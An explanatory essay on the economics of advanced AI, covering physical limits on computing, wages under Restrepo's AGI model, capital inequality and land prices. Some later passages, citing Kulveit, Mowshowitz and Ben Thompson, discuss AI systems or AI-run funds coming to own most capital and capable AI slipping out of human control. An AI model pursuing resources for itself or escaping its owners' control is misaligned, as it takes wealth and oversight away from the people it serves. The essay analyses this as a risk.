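Ordinary computers erase bits all the time. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) gives the example of an AND gate, a circuit that outputs 1 only when both of its inputs are 1. An output of 0 could come from any of three pairs of inputs, and the output doesn't show which. Lloyd explains in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* why losing that information produces heat. Under the laws of physics, information can't be destroyed, so it passes into the random motion of molecules.

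Today's chips are nowhere near the Landauer limit. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) calculates that Nvidia's H100 performs about 1.4 × 10^12 operations per joule on 16-bit numbers. It estimates that a very simple 4-bit operation needs between 30 and 3,000 transistor switches, and that a 16-bit one needs about 16 times as many. If each switch erases one bit, the H100 uses between about 5,000 and 500,000 times the minimum energy.

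Today's type of chip will probably stop improving well before it closes that gap. A transistor that switched at the Landauer minimum would make too many errors, and a reliable one needs 10 to 100 times more energy. Chips also use energy to charge the wires between transistors, and engineers have hardly reduced the energy needed per millimetre of wire in the past 15 years. Ho and colleagues considered both uses of energy and estimated a likely ceiling of about 200 times the efficiency of the H100, though it could be as low as roughly 40 times or as high as roughly 1,000.

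If efficiency keeps improving by 40% a year, chips would reach the central estimate about 16 years after the H100, or around 2039, with a range from about 2034 to 2044. Running a brain's worth of computing on 12 watts would require chips more than 800 times as efficient as today's, which is possible only near the top of the range of efficiency estimates. Once efficiency stops improving, compute can grow only as fast as the power supply, apart from gains in software. A fixed number of watts would then shrink as a share of total power at the same rate as a fixed number of operations shrinks as a share of total compute.

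Reversible computing might avoid this limit. A reversible computer keeps enough information at each step to run the step backwards, so it doesn't have to erase bits. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can do any computation this way. In principle, the energy lost per operation could fall below Landauer's minimum. But engineers would have to redesign chips substantially. Ho and colleagues leave such machines out of their estimate.

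Lloyd derives a different limit on computing speed, which also applies to reversible computers. It depends on how much energy a computer contains, not how much it uses up. A system with energy E can perform at most 2E / πħ elementary operations a second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. That is about 6 × 10^33 operations a second per joule. A one-kilogram computer that could use all its mass as energy for computing could perform 5 × 10^50 operations a second. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* argues that gravity makes the true limit between a thousand and a billion times lower. Even that lower limit is so far above the speed of any existing machine that energy supply and heat will restrict computing long before it does.

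### Where the share stops falling

Suppose people keep 20 terawatts and everything else grows until it reaches a ceiling. If all growth stays on Earth and stops at 6 °C of waste-heat warming, the human share falls to about 0.2%, or 0.06% if all the power is solar. If a Dyson swarm captures the Sun's whole output, the share falls to 5 × 10^-14, or one part in 19 trillion. The final share therefore depends far more on whether growth leaves the planet than on what happens on Earth.

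The human share could still become small within Earth's physical limits. It would reach 1% if total power use rose to 2,000 terawatts. The waste heat would add about 1.2 °C of warming, on top of a similar amount that greenhouse gases have already caused.

How small the human share of compute could become also depends on the hardware. The Sun's whole output could power about 10^41 operations a second on chips that match Ho and colleagues' central estimate for energy efficiency. All human brains together would then provide less than one part in 10^15 of total compute. Reversible computers could reduce that share further.

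The heat limit applies to people too. Everyone living on Earth has to use energy there, and together they could use at most around 10,000 terawatts without warming it by 6 °C, unless they relied on solar power or shaded the planet. That is less than one part in 30 billion of the Sun's output. They could own a much larger share of a Dyson swarm and receive the results of its computing, but they couldn't use most of its energy on Earth. To have a large share of the Sun's power, humans would have to own or control most of that share remotely, or live in space.

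While the total energy supply is growing, people can get more energy without leaving less for anyone else. Once the supply reaches a ceiling, every extra watt for people has to come from some other use.

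## What would human work earn if machines could do all of it?

Most people pay for energy and everything else with wages, so how much they can still buy depends partly on what employers would pay them once machines could do the same work. Workers now receive most of the income in rich economies. In US private business, the labour share, the part of income paid to workers, averaged 65% between 1950 and 2023, according to *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026).

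In Restrepo's model of an economy with AGI, labour's share of income falls to zero, but total wages end up at least as high as they were before AGI.

### Measuring work in compute

Restrepo divides the economy into tasks. People can do a task, computers can do it, or both can, and the total amount done is

X = L + Q / α

L is the human labour in the task, Q is the compute (or compute and energy together, for physical work), and α is the number of units of compute needed to do one unit of human work. AGI in this model means that α is finite for every task, so a machine can always do the job, though it may need an enormous amount of compute. Restrepo also assumes that total compute grows without limit.

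Some tasks are bottlenecks, meaning the economy can't keep growing unless more of them get done or their value rises without limit. Producing food, generating energy and doing science are likely examples. Other work is supplementary, meaning the economy can grow without more of it. Restrepo's suggested examples are hospitality, arts and crafts, and perhaps academic economics.

Machines eventually do all bottleneck work. Suppose only people grew food while machines made more and more of everything else. Food would become scarcer relative to the rest, and its price would rise until growing it by machine was worthwhile, however much compute that took. Supplementary work never becomes that valuable, so some of it may continue to be done only by people.

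This seems to contradict David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage, that two countries gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. *What will remain for people to do* gives that principle as one reason some work would be left for humans. Restrepo agrees that people could still have jobs. But when one trading partner is vastly larger, it makes both goods, and its costs set the price of each. Machines are the larger partner here, so the cost of compute sets the value of human work.

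The formula for output is simplest if every task is a bottleneck. Each unit of labour in a task saves α units of compute, so we can count it as α units. Workers and machines then contribute to a single pool. The model has constant returns to scale, which means that doubling all the work doubles output, so output is proportional to the size of the pool:

Y = A (Q + H)

Q is now the economy's total compute, H is all human work measured in compute, and A is the output that one more unit of compute produces.

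Suppose a worker can either translate or keep accounts. If a machine needs 5 units of compute to do an hour of her translation and 20 to do an hour of her accounting, she adds more to output by keeping accounts, because that frees 20 units of compute for other uses. In a competitive market, her hourly wage is what those 20 units would produce, or 20A, where A is the output of one unit. Her work keeps its value because compute is scarce and has other uses.

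Total wages are therefore AH. Dividing them by output gives

labour share = AH / A(Q + H) = H / (Q + H)

The table shows what happens when human work is worth 100 units of compute, A is 1, and machine compute keeps growing.

| Machine compute (Q) | Output | Total wages | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 100 | 9.1% |
| 10,000 | 10,100 | 100 | 1.0% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,100 | 100 | 0.01% |

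Output grows 5,000-fold, but wages stay the same. Doing supplementary work would not help people escape this, because it pays less than the cost of the compute needed to replace them. If their pay rose above that cost, firms would automate the work.

Wages stay flat only if technology does not improve. Restrepo also considers an economy in which AI does scientific research, which makes every unit of compute and human work more productive. If compute grows at a rate g, technology grows at g/β, where β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Output grows at the sum of the two rates. His equation for output implies that wages rise at the same rate as technology. With compute growing at 30% a year and β equal to 3, for example, wages would grow by 10% a year and output by 40%, so the labour share would still go to zero.

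Hourly pay equals the labour share multiplied by output per hour, so automation can lower the labour share and still raise pay if it raises output per hour enough. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that the falling labour share accounted for 16% of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. In all twelve industrialised countries it covers, the labour share is still above the level at which wages would be highest, so more automation should raise pay. Below that level, more automation would lower pay, so these countries' experience is a poor guide to what would happen with a labour share near zero.

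### How much compute is human work worth?

Restrepo puts the world's computing capacity at about 10^21 operations a second and its long-run potential at up to 10^54. He estimates one human brain at 10^16 to 10^18 in one place and 10^15 to 10^18 in another.

The figure of 10^21 is out of date because it relies on an estimate for early 2023. Epoch AI's count of chips sold implies about 1.5 × 10^22. The correction makes little difference so far, lowering the human share of compute from 99.99% to 99.8% even with the lowest estimate of the brain's compute.

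The figure of 10^54 is far more speculative. Ho and colleagues estimate how efficient today's type of chip is likely to get at best, and at that efficiency even the Sun's whole output would power only about 10^41 operations a second. The labour share could become tiny long before that. If chips this efficient used all the power that people could release on Earth before waste heat warmed it by 6 °C, they would perform about 3 × 10^30 operations a second. Human work would then be worth between 0.0003% and 0.3% of total compute.

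Brain compute may also be the wrong measure of H, the compute needed to copy people's work, because copying the work could take much less compute than matching the brains. A chatbot's answer takes around 10^14 operations, which a brain running at 10^16 operations a second would do in a hundredth of a second. If copying a worker took 10^12 operations a second, copying all human work would take 8 × 10^21 operations a second, and the human share of compute would already be about 35%. The labour share is much higher because machines still can't do most people's jobs.

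Better algorithms shrink H further. *Discussion* (Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian, 2025), a published response to Restrepo, reports that algorithmic progress between 2014 and 2023 was equivalent to a 22,000-fold increase in the compute used to train language models, compared with a 45-fold increase from more efficient hardware. In Restrepo's model, halving α for every task halves H but doubles what each unit of compute produces, so wages stay the same and the labour share falls. A worker will earn less if the compute needed to copy their task falls faster than it does for other tasks.

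Thompson and colleagues doubt that compute will keep growing as Restrepo assumes. Annual gains in microprocessor performance fell from 52% in 1994–2003 to 4% in 2015–2018. AI chips have improved faster, but they face the same limits on how small transistors can get. They also cite a study of jobs that computer vision could already do, which found that employing people would remain cheaper in many cases for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year.

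A slowdown would delay the fall in the labour share without preventing it. To keep the share near one half, compute would have to stop growing when it roughly equalled H. If brains are the right measure, that would be at around 10^25 to 10^28 operations a second, which is hundreds to hundreds of thousands of times today's level. The physical limits on Earth are higher, so growth would have to stop because of the cost of building more compute.

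### Would wages really hold up?

Restrepo's proof that total wages don't fall uses an imaginary zone without AGI. Suppose 1% of workers, with the same mix of skills as everyone else, move there and work as people did before AGI. Under constant returns to scale, they produce 1% of what the old economy produced. All of the old economy's output went to workers, since in the proof it has no compute to pay for. When the 1% leave, the AGI economy's output falls by the amount they earned there.

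The proof assumes that competition already gets as much output as possible from the available workers and machines, so the move can't raise total output. The workers must therefore already earn at least as much in the AGI economy as they would produce in the zone. If their pay had fallen from 100 to 80, moving them would add 20 to total output, and some employer would already have profited by doing it.

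The argument works only if compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. Farmers in the zone would need land and workshops would need electricity, and they would have to outbid AGI companies for both. Restrepo acknowledges this but replies that AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy. He adds that the combined total of wages and returns to those resources would still rise, though that would be little help to a worker who owns no land.

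Thompson and colleagues raise a different problem. The proof compares full automation with no automation, whereas today's workers already use a great deal of it. We can adapt the proof by letting the zone take its portion of today's compute, Q0, as well as workers. If W0 and A0 are total wages and the price of compute today, and W and A are their later values, the same reasoning gives

W ≥ W0 + Q0 (A0 − A)

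The proof then rules out a fall in total wages only if compute is no more expensive than it is today. Compute could become more expensive if AI has enough profitable uses.

Restrepo finds that this could happen when the pace of automation depends on better algorithms rather than more compute. Firms then automate a task as soon as they learn how, which can raise the price of compute and suddenly cut some people's pay. The accountant whose work takes 20 units of compute to copy might earn 50A while nobody knows how to automate it and 20A the day after somebody learns how. When compute is the limit, firms automate each task only once doing so becomes cheap enough, and total wages rise smoothly.

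Even if total wages rise, the pay of particular workers can fall permanently. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas describes research by David Autor and Neil Thompson on how wages depend on which part of a job machines take over. Accounting software removed the simpler parts of bookkeeping, so fewer people could do the remaining work, and their wages rose. Inventory systems removed the harder parts of warehouse work, so more people could do it and wages fell.

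### Tasks that hold back the rest

Restrepo's result would fail if people always had to do some essential task. Jones and Tonetti study an economy of "weak links", in which more of one task hardly makes up for a shortage of another. They measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which they set at 0.3, in line with a review of earlier estimates. When σ is below 1, output stays limited by the scarcest task even if machines do everything else in unlimited amounts.

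Computing fits this view. A chip today has 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, but the share of US business income that pays for computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% because computing became so cheap.

If machines became infinitely good at tasks that now account for a fraction s of the economy, and nothing else changed, output would be multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

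Software makes up about 2% of the US economy, so producing unlimited software would raise output by less than 1%. Jones and Tonetti estimate that work a person could do remotely on a computer makes up about a third of the economy. Unlimited amounts of that work would raise output by less than a fifth.

In the long run, the outcome depends on the last few tasks left to automate. The table shows the results Jones and Tonetti get when they fit their model to the history of US private business.

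| Can machines do the last tasks? | Long-run labour share | Long-run growth |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, all of them | 0% | Accelerates without limit |
| Almost: the fraction left to people keeps shrinking but never reaches zero | About 64% | Rises very slowly towards 19% a year |
| No, people always do some of them | 100% | Falls to about 0.5% a year |

Restrepo's definition of AGI puts the economy in the first row. The labour share survives only if there is an essential task that no amount of compute can do. A task that is merely hard to automate has a high α, which raises the wage of the people who do it but still limits that wage. Jones and Tonetti's examples include helping a patient with dementia through a confused night and rewiring a renovated building. They expect people to keep doing such work for at least several decades, which is a much weaker claim than saying machines could never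 do it.

A society could also create such a task by law. *What will remain for people to do* argues that some decisions may require a person's moral judgement. But reserving those decisions for people would keep the labour share up only if the decisions took more human time as the economy grew. If one official could approve a million transactions with a single signature, the economy could grow without officials earning much more.

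Workers who kept all of national income in this way might not be especially rich. If people still did 5% of tasks, perfect machines for the other 95% would raise output only about 3.6-fold. After that, output would grow only as fast as people got better at the remaining work.

Weak links could greatly affect the timing. In the version based on private business, the three paths for growth look the same for the next 75 years. In another version, in which the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, full automation makes incomes infinite before 2060. The evidence for choosing between the versions is thin, because Jones and Tonetti estimated past automation by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over and when. They call this a "heroic measurement". They estimate that machines in private business improve at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers.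 If automation actually happened half as fast as they estimated, that minimum drops to 0.1 points.

### Paying for a person

People may value some work because a human does it. Thompson and colleagues give the example of professional athletes, since spectators pay to see their struggle and achievement. Restrepo replies that enough compute could make up for a missing human touch. He imagines an AI therapist that matches the best in the world, knows its patient perfectly and is always available. His argument is more convincing for therapy than for sport. But Thompson and colleagues point out that the economy can keep growing without automating sport. If the value of athletes' work has a ceiling and output doesn't, their share of national income still goes to zero.

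Imas, an economist, thinks demand for such work will grow. He calls this work the relational sector and includes teaching, nursing, childcare and hospitality as well as the arts. As machines make ordinary goods cheap, he expects people to spend much of the money left over on services from other people. People can eat only so much, so they spent their rising incomes on other things, and farming's share of American workers fell from about 40% in 1900 to less than 2% today. Research that Imas cites attributes over 75% of such shifts between industries to rising incomes and the rest to changing prices.

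Imas also ran an experiment with Graelin Mandel in which people bid for art prints. Making a print one of a kind, instead of one of many, raised its value by 44% if it was human-made but by only 21% if it was made with AI. The experiment shows that AI's involvement makes a print feel less exclusive, but not how people would divide their spending if they were a hundred times richer.

Even a mild taste for human work could keep the labour share high, as Philip Trammell explains in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). He supposes that a person's satisfaction is

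u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

where K is what machines provide and L is what people provide. Machines can supply up to 10 units of satisfaction and people only 1. But each extra machine-made good adds less than the one before, so its price falls. With L fixed at 1, the labour share is 12% when K is 2, 52% when K is 5 and 99% when K is 10. Buyers have so many machine-made goods that they spend nearly all their money on the one thing that is still scarce.

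Trammell doubts this will happen, mainly because people keep inventing new things to buy. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and spend the rest of their income on singers. Later generations spent their extra income on cars and smartphones instead. Coca-Cola's original drink similarly fell from over 50% of US soda sales in 1940 to under 20% today, as rivals introduced new drinks. AI could invent new products faster than people ever have.

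Human services also take time to enjoy. If machine-made entertainment becomes good enough, some people might skip a concert by human musicians even if it were free, because they would have a better way to spend the evening. Human services would also compete for people's money with other scarce things, such as minerals and natural beaches.

Imas replies that craftsmen lost out to factories when most households were poor and cared more about a shirt's price than who had made it. He expects spending to move back towards human work once cheap goods cover everyone's needs, since the rich already buy handmade clothes and original art. In a comment on Imas's essay, Trammell objects that the rich have probably always spent more on such things, yet societies hundreds of times richer than those of the Dark Ages still spend almost nothing on human performers. Joachim Hubmer's research, which both of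 them cite, finds that richer American households spend a larger fraction of their budgets on labour-intensive goods. But the US labour share has fallen, because new technology has created more uses for capital.

The labour share would stay above zero only if spending on human services kept pace with spending on everything else, including products that nobody has invented yet. Imas claims only that labour will remain a substantial part of the economy, and accepts that its share may shrink. His evidence makes a slower decline likely, but Trammell's historical examples are a strong reason to doubt that the decline would stop.

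Even if the labour share did stop falling, most workers might gain little. According to the Forethought essay, the share could settle below 5%, or a few star entertainers could earn most of it. Everyone else would then depend on low wages, income from property or transfers from people who own the machines.

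## Would humans who own capital keep their share?

People who can't live on wages could live on income from capital, such as machines, land and company shares. If humans own the AI economy, their wealth could grow along with it. But Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, argue that nearly everything would eventually belong to the people who start out richest, save most and earn the best returns. By the same reasoning, the human share as a whole could also shrink, because a company or fund run by AI might save more than any person.

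### Why workers have gained from capital so far

Thomas Piketty argued in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that inequality tends to keep growing, because the rich save more than the poor and get higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, since machines have needed people to run them. An extra hammer adds little when every worker already has one. As the rich accumulate capital, each machine earns them less, and workers earn more because they are scarcer relative to machines.

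The elasticity of substitution, σ, can measure how easily capital replaces labour. If K is the amount of capital, L is the amount of labour and technology stays the same, a standard model gives

capital income / labour income = c × (K / L)^((σ − 1) / σ)

where c is a constant. Suppose capital earns 40% of all income and then grows tenfold while the number of workers stays the same. If σ is 0.5, the capital share falls to about 6%. If σ is 2, it rises to about 68%.

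Most evidence puts σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, below 1. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States. They add that if machines could already produce goods without workers, each advance in technology should have made growth faster, yet the richest economies have grown at a roughly steady rate for centuries. Piketty's main evidence for a high σ came from Britain and France in the mid-twentieth century, when capital was scarce and its share of income dipped, but heavy regulation of capital at the time could also explain the dip.

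Full automation would raise σ above 1, because robots could run, repair and build other robots. The capital share would then approach 100%, which is consistent with Restrepo's model, where the labour share falls to zero.

The economist Brian Albrecht accepts that AI could raise capital's share of income but doubts that it would reach 100%. In Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), he points out that investors add capital only while its return covers depreciation and rewards them for waiting. AI chips might lose 30% of their value a year as better ones appear. If savers also want 3% for waiting, capital has to earn more than 33% a year, no matter how much of it already exists. If the return drops below that level, capital stops growing and its share might settle at 70% or 80%.

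Depreciation limits the growth of capital less than it seems to. If new chips did 40% more work each year for the same price, an old chip would lose 29% of its value in a year but still do as much work as before, and the money spent on replacing it would buy more computing. Shortages of land and energy are a better reason to expect capital to stop growing. But even if the economy stopped growing at Earth's waste-heat limit, labour's share of income could be tiny.

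### Who owns capital now

If most income comes from capital, the distribution of income will depend on who owns it. Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for US incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for shares in listed companies. The wealthiest 1% of households own 54% of those shares, and the poorer half own 1%. The highest income Gini recorded for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

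The poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in real estate, mostly their own homes. An ordinary house in Kansas City won't help build robots, and the very rich won't compete to own it. Little of its price pays for the amount of land it sits on. The price of a typical US house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana.

Small investors also can't easily buy into young companies. The fraction of US corporate capital that belongs to private firms, whose shares don't trade on a stock exchange, rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Trammell and Patel link the rise to the growing importance of ideas and software, which outsiders find hard to value. Small investors can't afford to investigate such firms the way large investors can.

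Some of the biggest private companies have since sold shares to the public. SpaceX raised $75 billion in June 2026, and Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in November (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Anthropic set aside up to 20% of its offering for ordinary investors (Revell, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, 2026). Many Americans may soon own some of the company through index funds in their retirement plans (Revell, *Anthropic makes stock market debut*).

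These investors bought in after founders, employees and private investors had collected the gains from Anthropic's growth into a trillion-dollar company. Anthropic was worth over $2 trillion at its peak on the first day, which implies that the offering covered at most about 6% of the company and the part for ordinary investors about 1%.

Ownership is also uneven between countries. Poor countries have on average grown faster than rich ones for about 75 years, because imported machines and methods made their workers much more productive. Trammell and Patel expect poor countries to catch up more slowly, or stop catching up, once machines can run without those workers. Each country's income would then depend mainly on the capital it already owned. Oil and minerals would help some poor countries, but natural resources earn only about 5% of world income.

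### How a small difference in saving grows

Suppose two owners start with equal wealth and both earn 20% a year, with continuous compounding. One reinvests everything. The other reinvests 80% of her income and spends the rest, so her wealth grows at 16% a year. After t years, her share of their combined wealth is

share = e^(0.16t) / (e^(0.20t) + e^(0.16t)) = 1 / (1 + e^(0.04t))

The table gives each owner's wealth as a multiple of what they started with.

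| Years | Owner who reinvests everything | Owner who spends a fifth of her income | Her share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 25 | 148 | 55 | 27% |
| 50 | 22,000 | 3,000 | 12% |
| 100 | 485 million | 8.9 million | 1.8% |

After a century she owns only 1.8% of the total, but her wealth and spending are both almost nine million times what they were at the start.

That fortune might not buy much more of the things that stay scarce. Trammell told Patel, in *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, that one robot might turn into a hundred within a year while the number of ballerinas stayed the same. Someone whose stock of robots grew a hundredfold might not be able to afford many more evenings at the ballet.

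Lower returns have the same effect as higher spending. An owner who reinvested everything but earned 16% would fall behind just as fast. Piketty found that the largest US university endowments earned the highest returns between 1980 and 2010, probably because they could hire better managers and choose from more investments. If everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return, Trammell and Patel expect inequality to level off, though perhaps at a Gini coefficient as high as 0.95. Any lasting difference in saving rates or returns would keep widening the gap.

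They say a steep worldwide tax on capital is essentially the only way to stop this, although they accept that a consumption tax could also equalise how much people can spend. Albrecht objects that a capital tax would lead people to save less, which would lower wages for as long as wages still mattered.

Attitudes to risk matter as well as thrift. If an investment triples half the time and becomes worthless the other half, it returns one and a half times the stake on average, but someone who puts in everything ten times in a row has only a one in 1,024 chance of avoiding ruin. Someone who puts in a quarter of her wealth each time multiplies her wealth by either 1.5 or 0.75, and over many rounds it grows by about 6% a round. A quarter is the stake given by the Kelly rule, which maximizes the average growth of the logarithm of wealth. If everyone saves at the same rate and has the same opportunities,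 people who roughly follow the Kelly rule will almost certainly own nearly everything in the long run.

### Why thrifty families don't own the world already

A family that reinvested its whole income for a thousand years should by now own most of the world, but no family does. Part of the reason is that heirs squander fortunes and foundations spend them, as Trammell said in the interview. Patel added that before index funds, heirs had no easy way to spread their money across the whole economy, so a family that missed the few most successful industries fell behind.

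Labour has also kept old fortunes from dominating the economy. People have been the world's most productive resource, and investors can't own the next generation. Children from families without capital grow up, earn wages, save and start companies. A machine belongs to whoever paid for it, and so does everything it makes, including other machines. Once machines do all the work, wealth could stay with its original owners for much longer.

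Trammell and Patel expect rich people to work harder at preserving their fortunes too, because a family that spent its capital could never earn it back. Trusts can already stop heirs from spending an inheritance quickly, and an AI trustee might follow its instructions more reliably than a human one. US law requires foundations to spend at least 5% of their assets a year. If they earned 20%, they could do that and still grow by 15%.

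### Owners that never spend

People have to spend something to live, while a company or fund run by AI might reinvest everything. But that reinvestment doesn't by itself reduce the human share. If people own all the company's shares, they own its new factories too. Most of Mark Zuckerberg's wealth grows this way, because it is in Meta shares, and Meta builds more data centres instead of paying out all its profits.

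The human share of ownership falls only when some capital has no human owner. That capital might belong to an AI system with a legal right to hold property, or to a foundation set up by a rich donor whose AI managers must expand a scientific programme forever. The foundation's AI managers would all be obeying a human instruction, but no living person would receive the income.

Suppose owners of this kind start with 1% of all capital and reinvest everything, while people own the other 99% and reinvest 80% of their income. If both earn 20% a year, the two groups own equal amounts after 115 years, and people own 1% after 230 years.

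Physical limits could stop the process before then. If capital needs energy in proportion to its value, energy use in this example would reach 520 times today's level after about 39 years, enough to warm the Earth by 6 °C. People would still own 95% of everything at that point. If growth continued beyond Earth, energy use would reach the Sun's whole output after about 175 years. People would then own 8%, or more than a trillion times the energy they use now. If they had reinvested only half their income, they would own about two millionths, which is still some 40 million times what they use now.

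People who owned growing assets would end up with far more than a fixed allowance of 20 terawatts. Once growth stopped, other owners could gain only what people chose to sell. As long as the law protected their property, people who lived within their income could keep what they had.

The example assumes that someone or something would keep saving forever. Imas doubts that many people would. He told Patel that most of the great industrialists wanted admiration and comfort, and eventually spent their money on things like libraries. If people had all the machine-made goods they wanted, returns would also fall, making saving less attractive.

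Trammell answers that a few exceptions would be enough, because their fortunes would outgrow everyone else's. Some people want to spread a religion or a political idea, or to fill the universe with happy lives, and such aims could use any amount of money. His argument is stronger for institutions than for individuals, since an institution can keep pursuing its founder's aim after the founder changes their mind. But a government could make institutions pay out more, as the United States already does with foundations on a small scale.

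### When new kinds of capital appear

Owners who save enough can still fall behind by holding the wrong assets. *Information Capital (in the 21st Century)* quotes Piketty's observation that capital was once mainly land and now takes industrial, financial and other forms. The Industrial Revolution moved wealth, and later political power, from landowning aristocrats to a business class. The landowners began with most of the wealth and could have paid for the factories, but those who kept their money in land missed most of the growth. A farm's output changed little from year to year, while a successful manufacturer could use the profits from one factory to build a second.

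AI could greatly speed up the creation of new kinds of capital. In a comment on Trammell and Patel's essay, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit predicts that AIs will own most of this new capital and that the human share will fall to roughly zero. He thinks AIs will make the best investments first because they will understand the new forms of capital better than human investors.

The obvious way to keep a share is to own a little of everything. An index fund does this for listed companies, but it can't buy shares in a start-up that pays for its own growth and never sells any. How much that matters depends on how much of the new wealth such companies create. Suppose existing owners start with everything, and newcomers take a tenth of the new wealth that existing owners would otherwise have received. Each time total wealth doubles, the existing owners' wealth grows to only 1.9 times what it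 was, so their share falls by 5%. Assuming again that wealth and energy use grow together, nine doublings would bring energy use to about the 6 °C limit on Earth, and 44 would bring it close to the Sun's whole output.

| New wealth that newcomers take | Existing owners' share after 9 doublings | Share after 44 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 80% |
| 10% | 63% | 10% |
| 50% | 7.5% | 0.0003% |

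If newcomers take a tenth of the new wealth in each doubling, the original owners are still more than 300 times richer after nine doublings. If the owners miss out on half of the new wealth each time, they lose most of their share, even if growth is confined to Earth.

The comparison with landowners is limited because manufacturers were people, so their rise changed which humans owned capital without reducing the human share. That share falls only if the newcomers are AI systems acting for themselves or funds with no human owner. Trammell and Patel instead expect AI entrepreneurs to be property themselves. The companies they start would belong to whoever owned the AI, so new people could no longer become rich through entrepreneurship.

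### Could an AI own property?

The two predictions differ mainly over whether the law will treat an AI entrepreneur as an owner or as an asset. *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*, which develops Kulveit's objection, argues that economists usually assume, without saying so, that it will be an asset. In ordinary economic models, people can own capital but not workers. AI systems may be as easy to copy as machines but make decisions as workers do. They might belong to people, or they might own themselves and buy things for their own purposes. The essay asks economists to state which they are assuming.

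Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, makes a similar complaint in *Dos Capital* (2026). He agrees that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their premises, and calls it "basic math". But they leave several of those premises unstated: that humans will remain the main owners of capital, that they will invest sensibly in a world they barely understand, and that others will respect their claims, even to whole galaxies. If AIs can own capital, he expects nearly all of it to end up with the AIs instructed to earn the highest returns.

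Mowshowitz also thinks AIs without property rights would find it hard to do business, but this seems less of a problem. Employees sign contracts and spend money for companies they don't own, and AI agents could do the same. A ban on AI ownership would be harder to enforce against a foundation that legally had human trustees but let its software make every decision.

Legal ownership might also bring people very little if AI managers reinvested all the profits, since shareholders could then raise money only by selling their shares to someone else. Shareholders can in principle replace managers, but whether they could replace managers far more capable than themselves would depend partly on who had more power.

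Ben Thompson, who writes about technology companies, doubts that such capable AI would remain under human control and within property law as it stood in 2025. In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, he expects ideas about property to change considerably as goods become abundant. That is a good reason not to assume that shares owned today will give their holders a claim on distant galaxies. But a new system could leave humans with more or less, since a government could spread ownership widely or lose the ability to protect it.

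Thompson also asks why anyone would need to own the robots if robots could satisfy every material desire. He assumes that the robots would work for people who had nothing to pay with. Mowshowitz replies to a similar argument that people with no income and no capital can't buy food even if prices fall. People with a little capital would be much safer if returns were high: $1,000 growing at 20% a year, compounded continuously, would become about $400,000 in 30 years. But they would still have to support themselves in the early years, and the price of land or food might rise faster than their savings.

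## Could a fixed income still buy land, food and energy?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* (2014) that if AI made total output astronomically large, even a minute fraction of it would be a fortune. Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, replies that the value of that fraction depends on prices. If food stayed scarce while total income soared, buyers with other uses for land and energy would drive up the price of food, and a minute fraction of income would buy very little of it. He gives the example of biofuel refineries, which buy crops to make fuel for cars, and links their demand to recent famines.

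Bostrom's claim holds for reproducible goods, whose supply can grow at roughly constant cost. If AI companies want a billion more shirts, factories can make them, and a shirt costs everyone else about the same as before. How much people can buy then depends only on the amount of their income. Pueyo's reply holds for goods in fixed supply, such as land on Earth, because a richer buyer's extra hectare has to come from someone else.

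### How much land a shrinking share buys

Let H be people's income, M the income of machines (meaning AI systems, or companies that spend only on their own growth) and N the number of hectares available. Suppose people and machines spend the same fraction a of their income on renting land. The rent per hectare, R, settles where total spending on land pays for all of it:

R = a(H + M) / N

people's land = aH / R

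people's land = N × H / (H + M)

The fraction a cancels out, so people's share of the land equals their share of total income, whether everyone spends 5% of their income on land or 50%.

In the table, there are 1,000 hectares of land, and everyone spends 10% of their income on land and the rest on machine-made goods that cost 1 each. People's income grows 100-fold, while total income grows 10,000-fold.

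| Total income | People's income | Human share | Machine-made goods people buy | Rent per hectare | Land people rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100% | 90 | 0.01 | 1,000 hectares |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% | 900 | 1 | 100 hectares |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1% | 9,000 | 100 | 10 hectares |

In the last row, people can afford a hundred times as many machine-made goods as at the start, but only a hundredth as much land. If their income had stayed at 100, they could rent just a tenth of a hectare.

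The world has roughly 4.8 billion hectares of farmland, including pasture, or about 6,000 square metres per person. If people had 1% of total income, they could rent 60 square metres each, the size of a small flat. That is too little land to grow a person's food for a year with ordinary farming, however many machine-made goods they owned.

Restrepo's proof that wages hold up doesn't cover this problem, because it depends on compute and human skill being the only scarce inputs. In *Taking AGI Literally*, the economist Tom Cunningham treats AGI as extra workers whose number doubles every year, and concludes that land, energy and minerals must eventually limit growth.

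### What would leave people with more

The result changes if machines want less land than people do. If people spend a fraction a of their income on land and machines spend a fraction b, people get

aH / (aH + bM)

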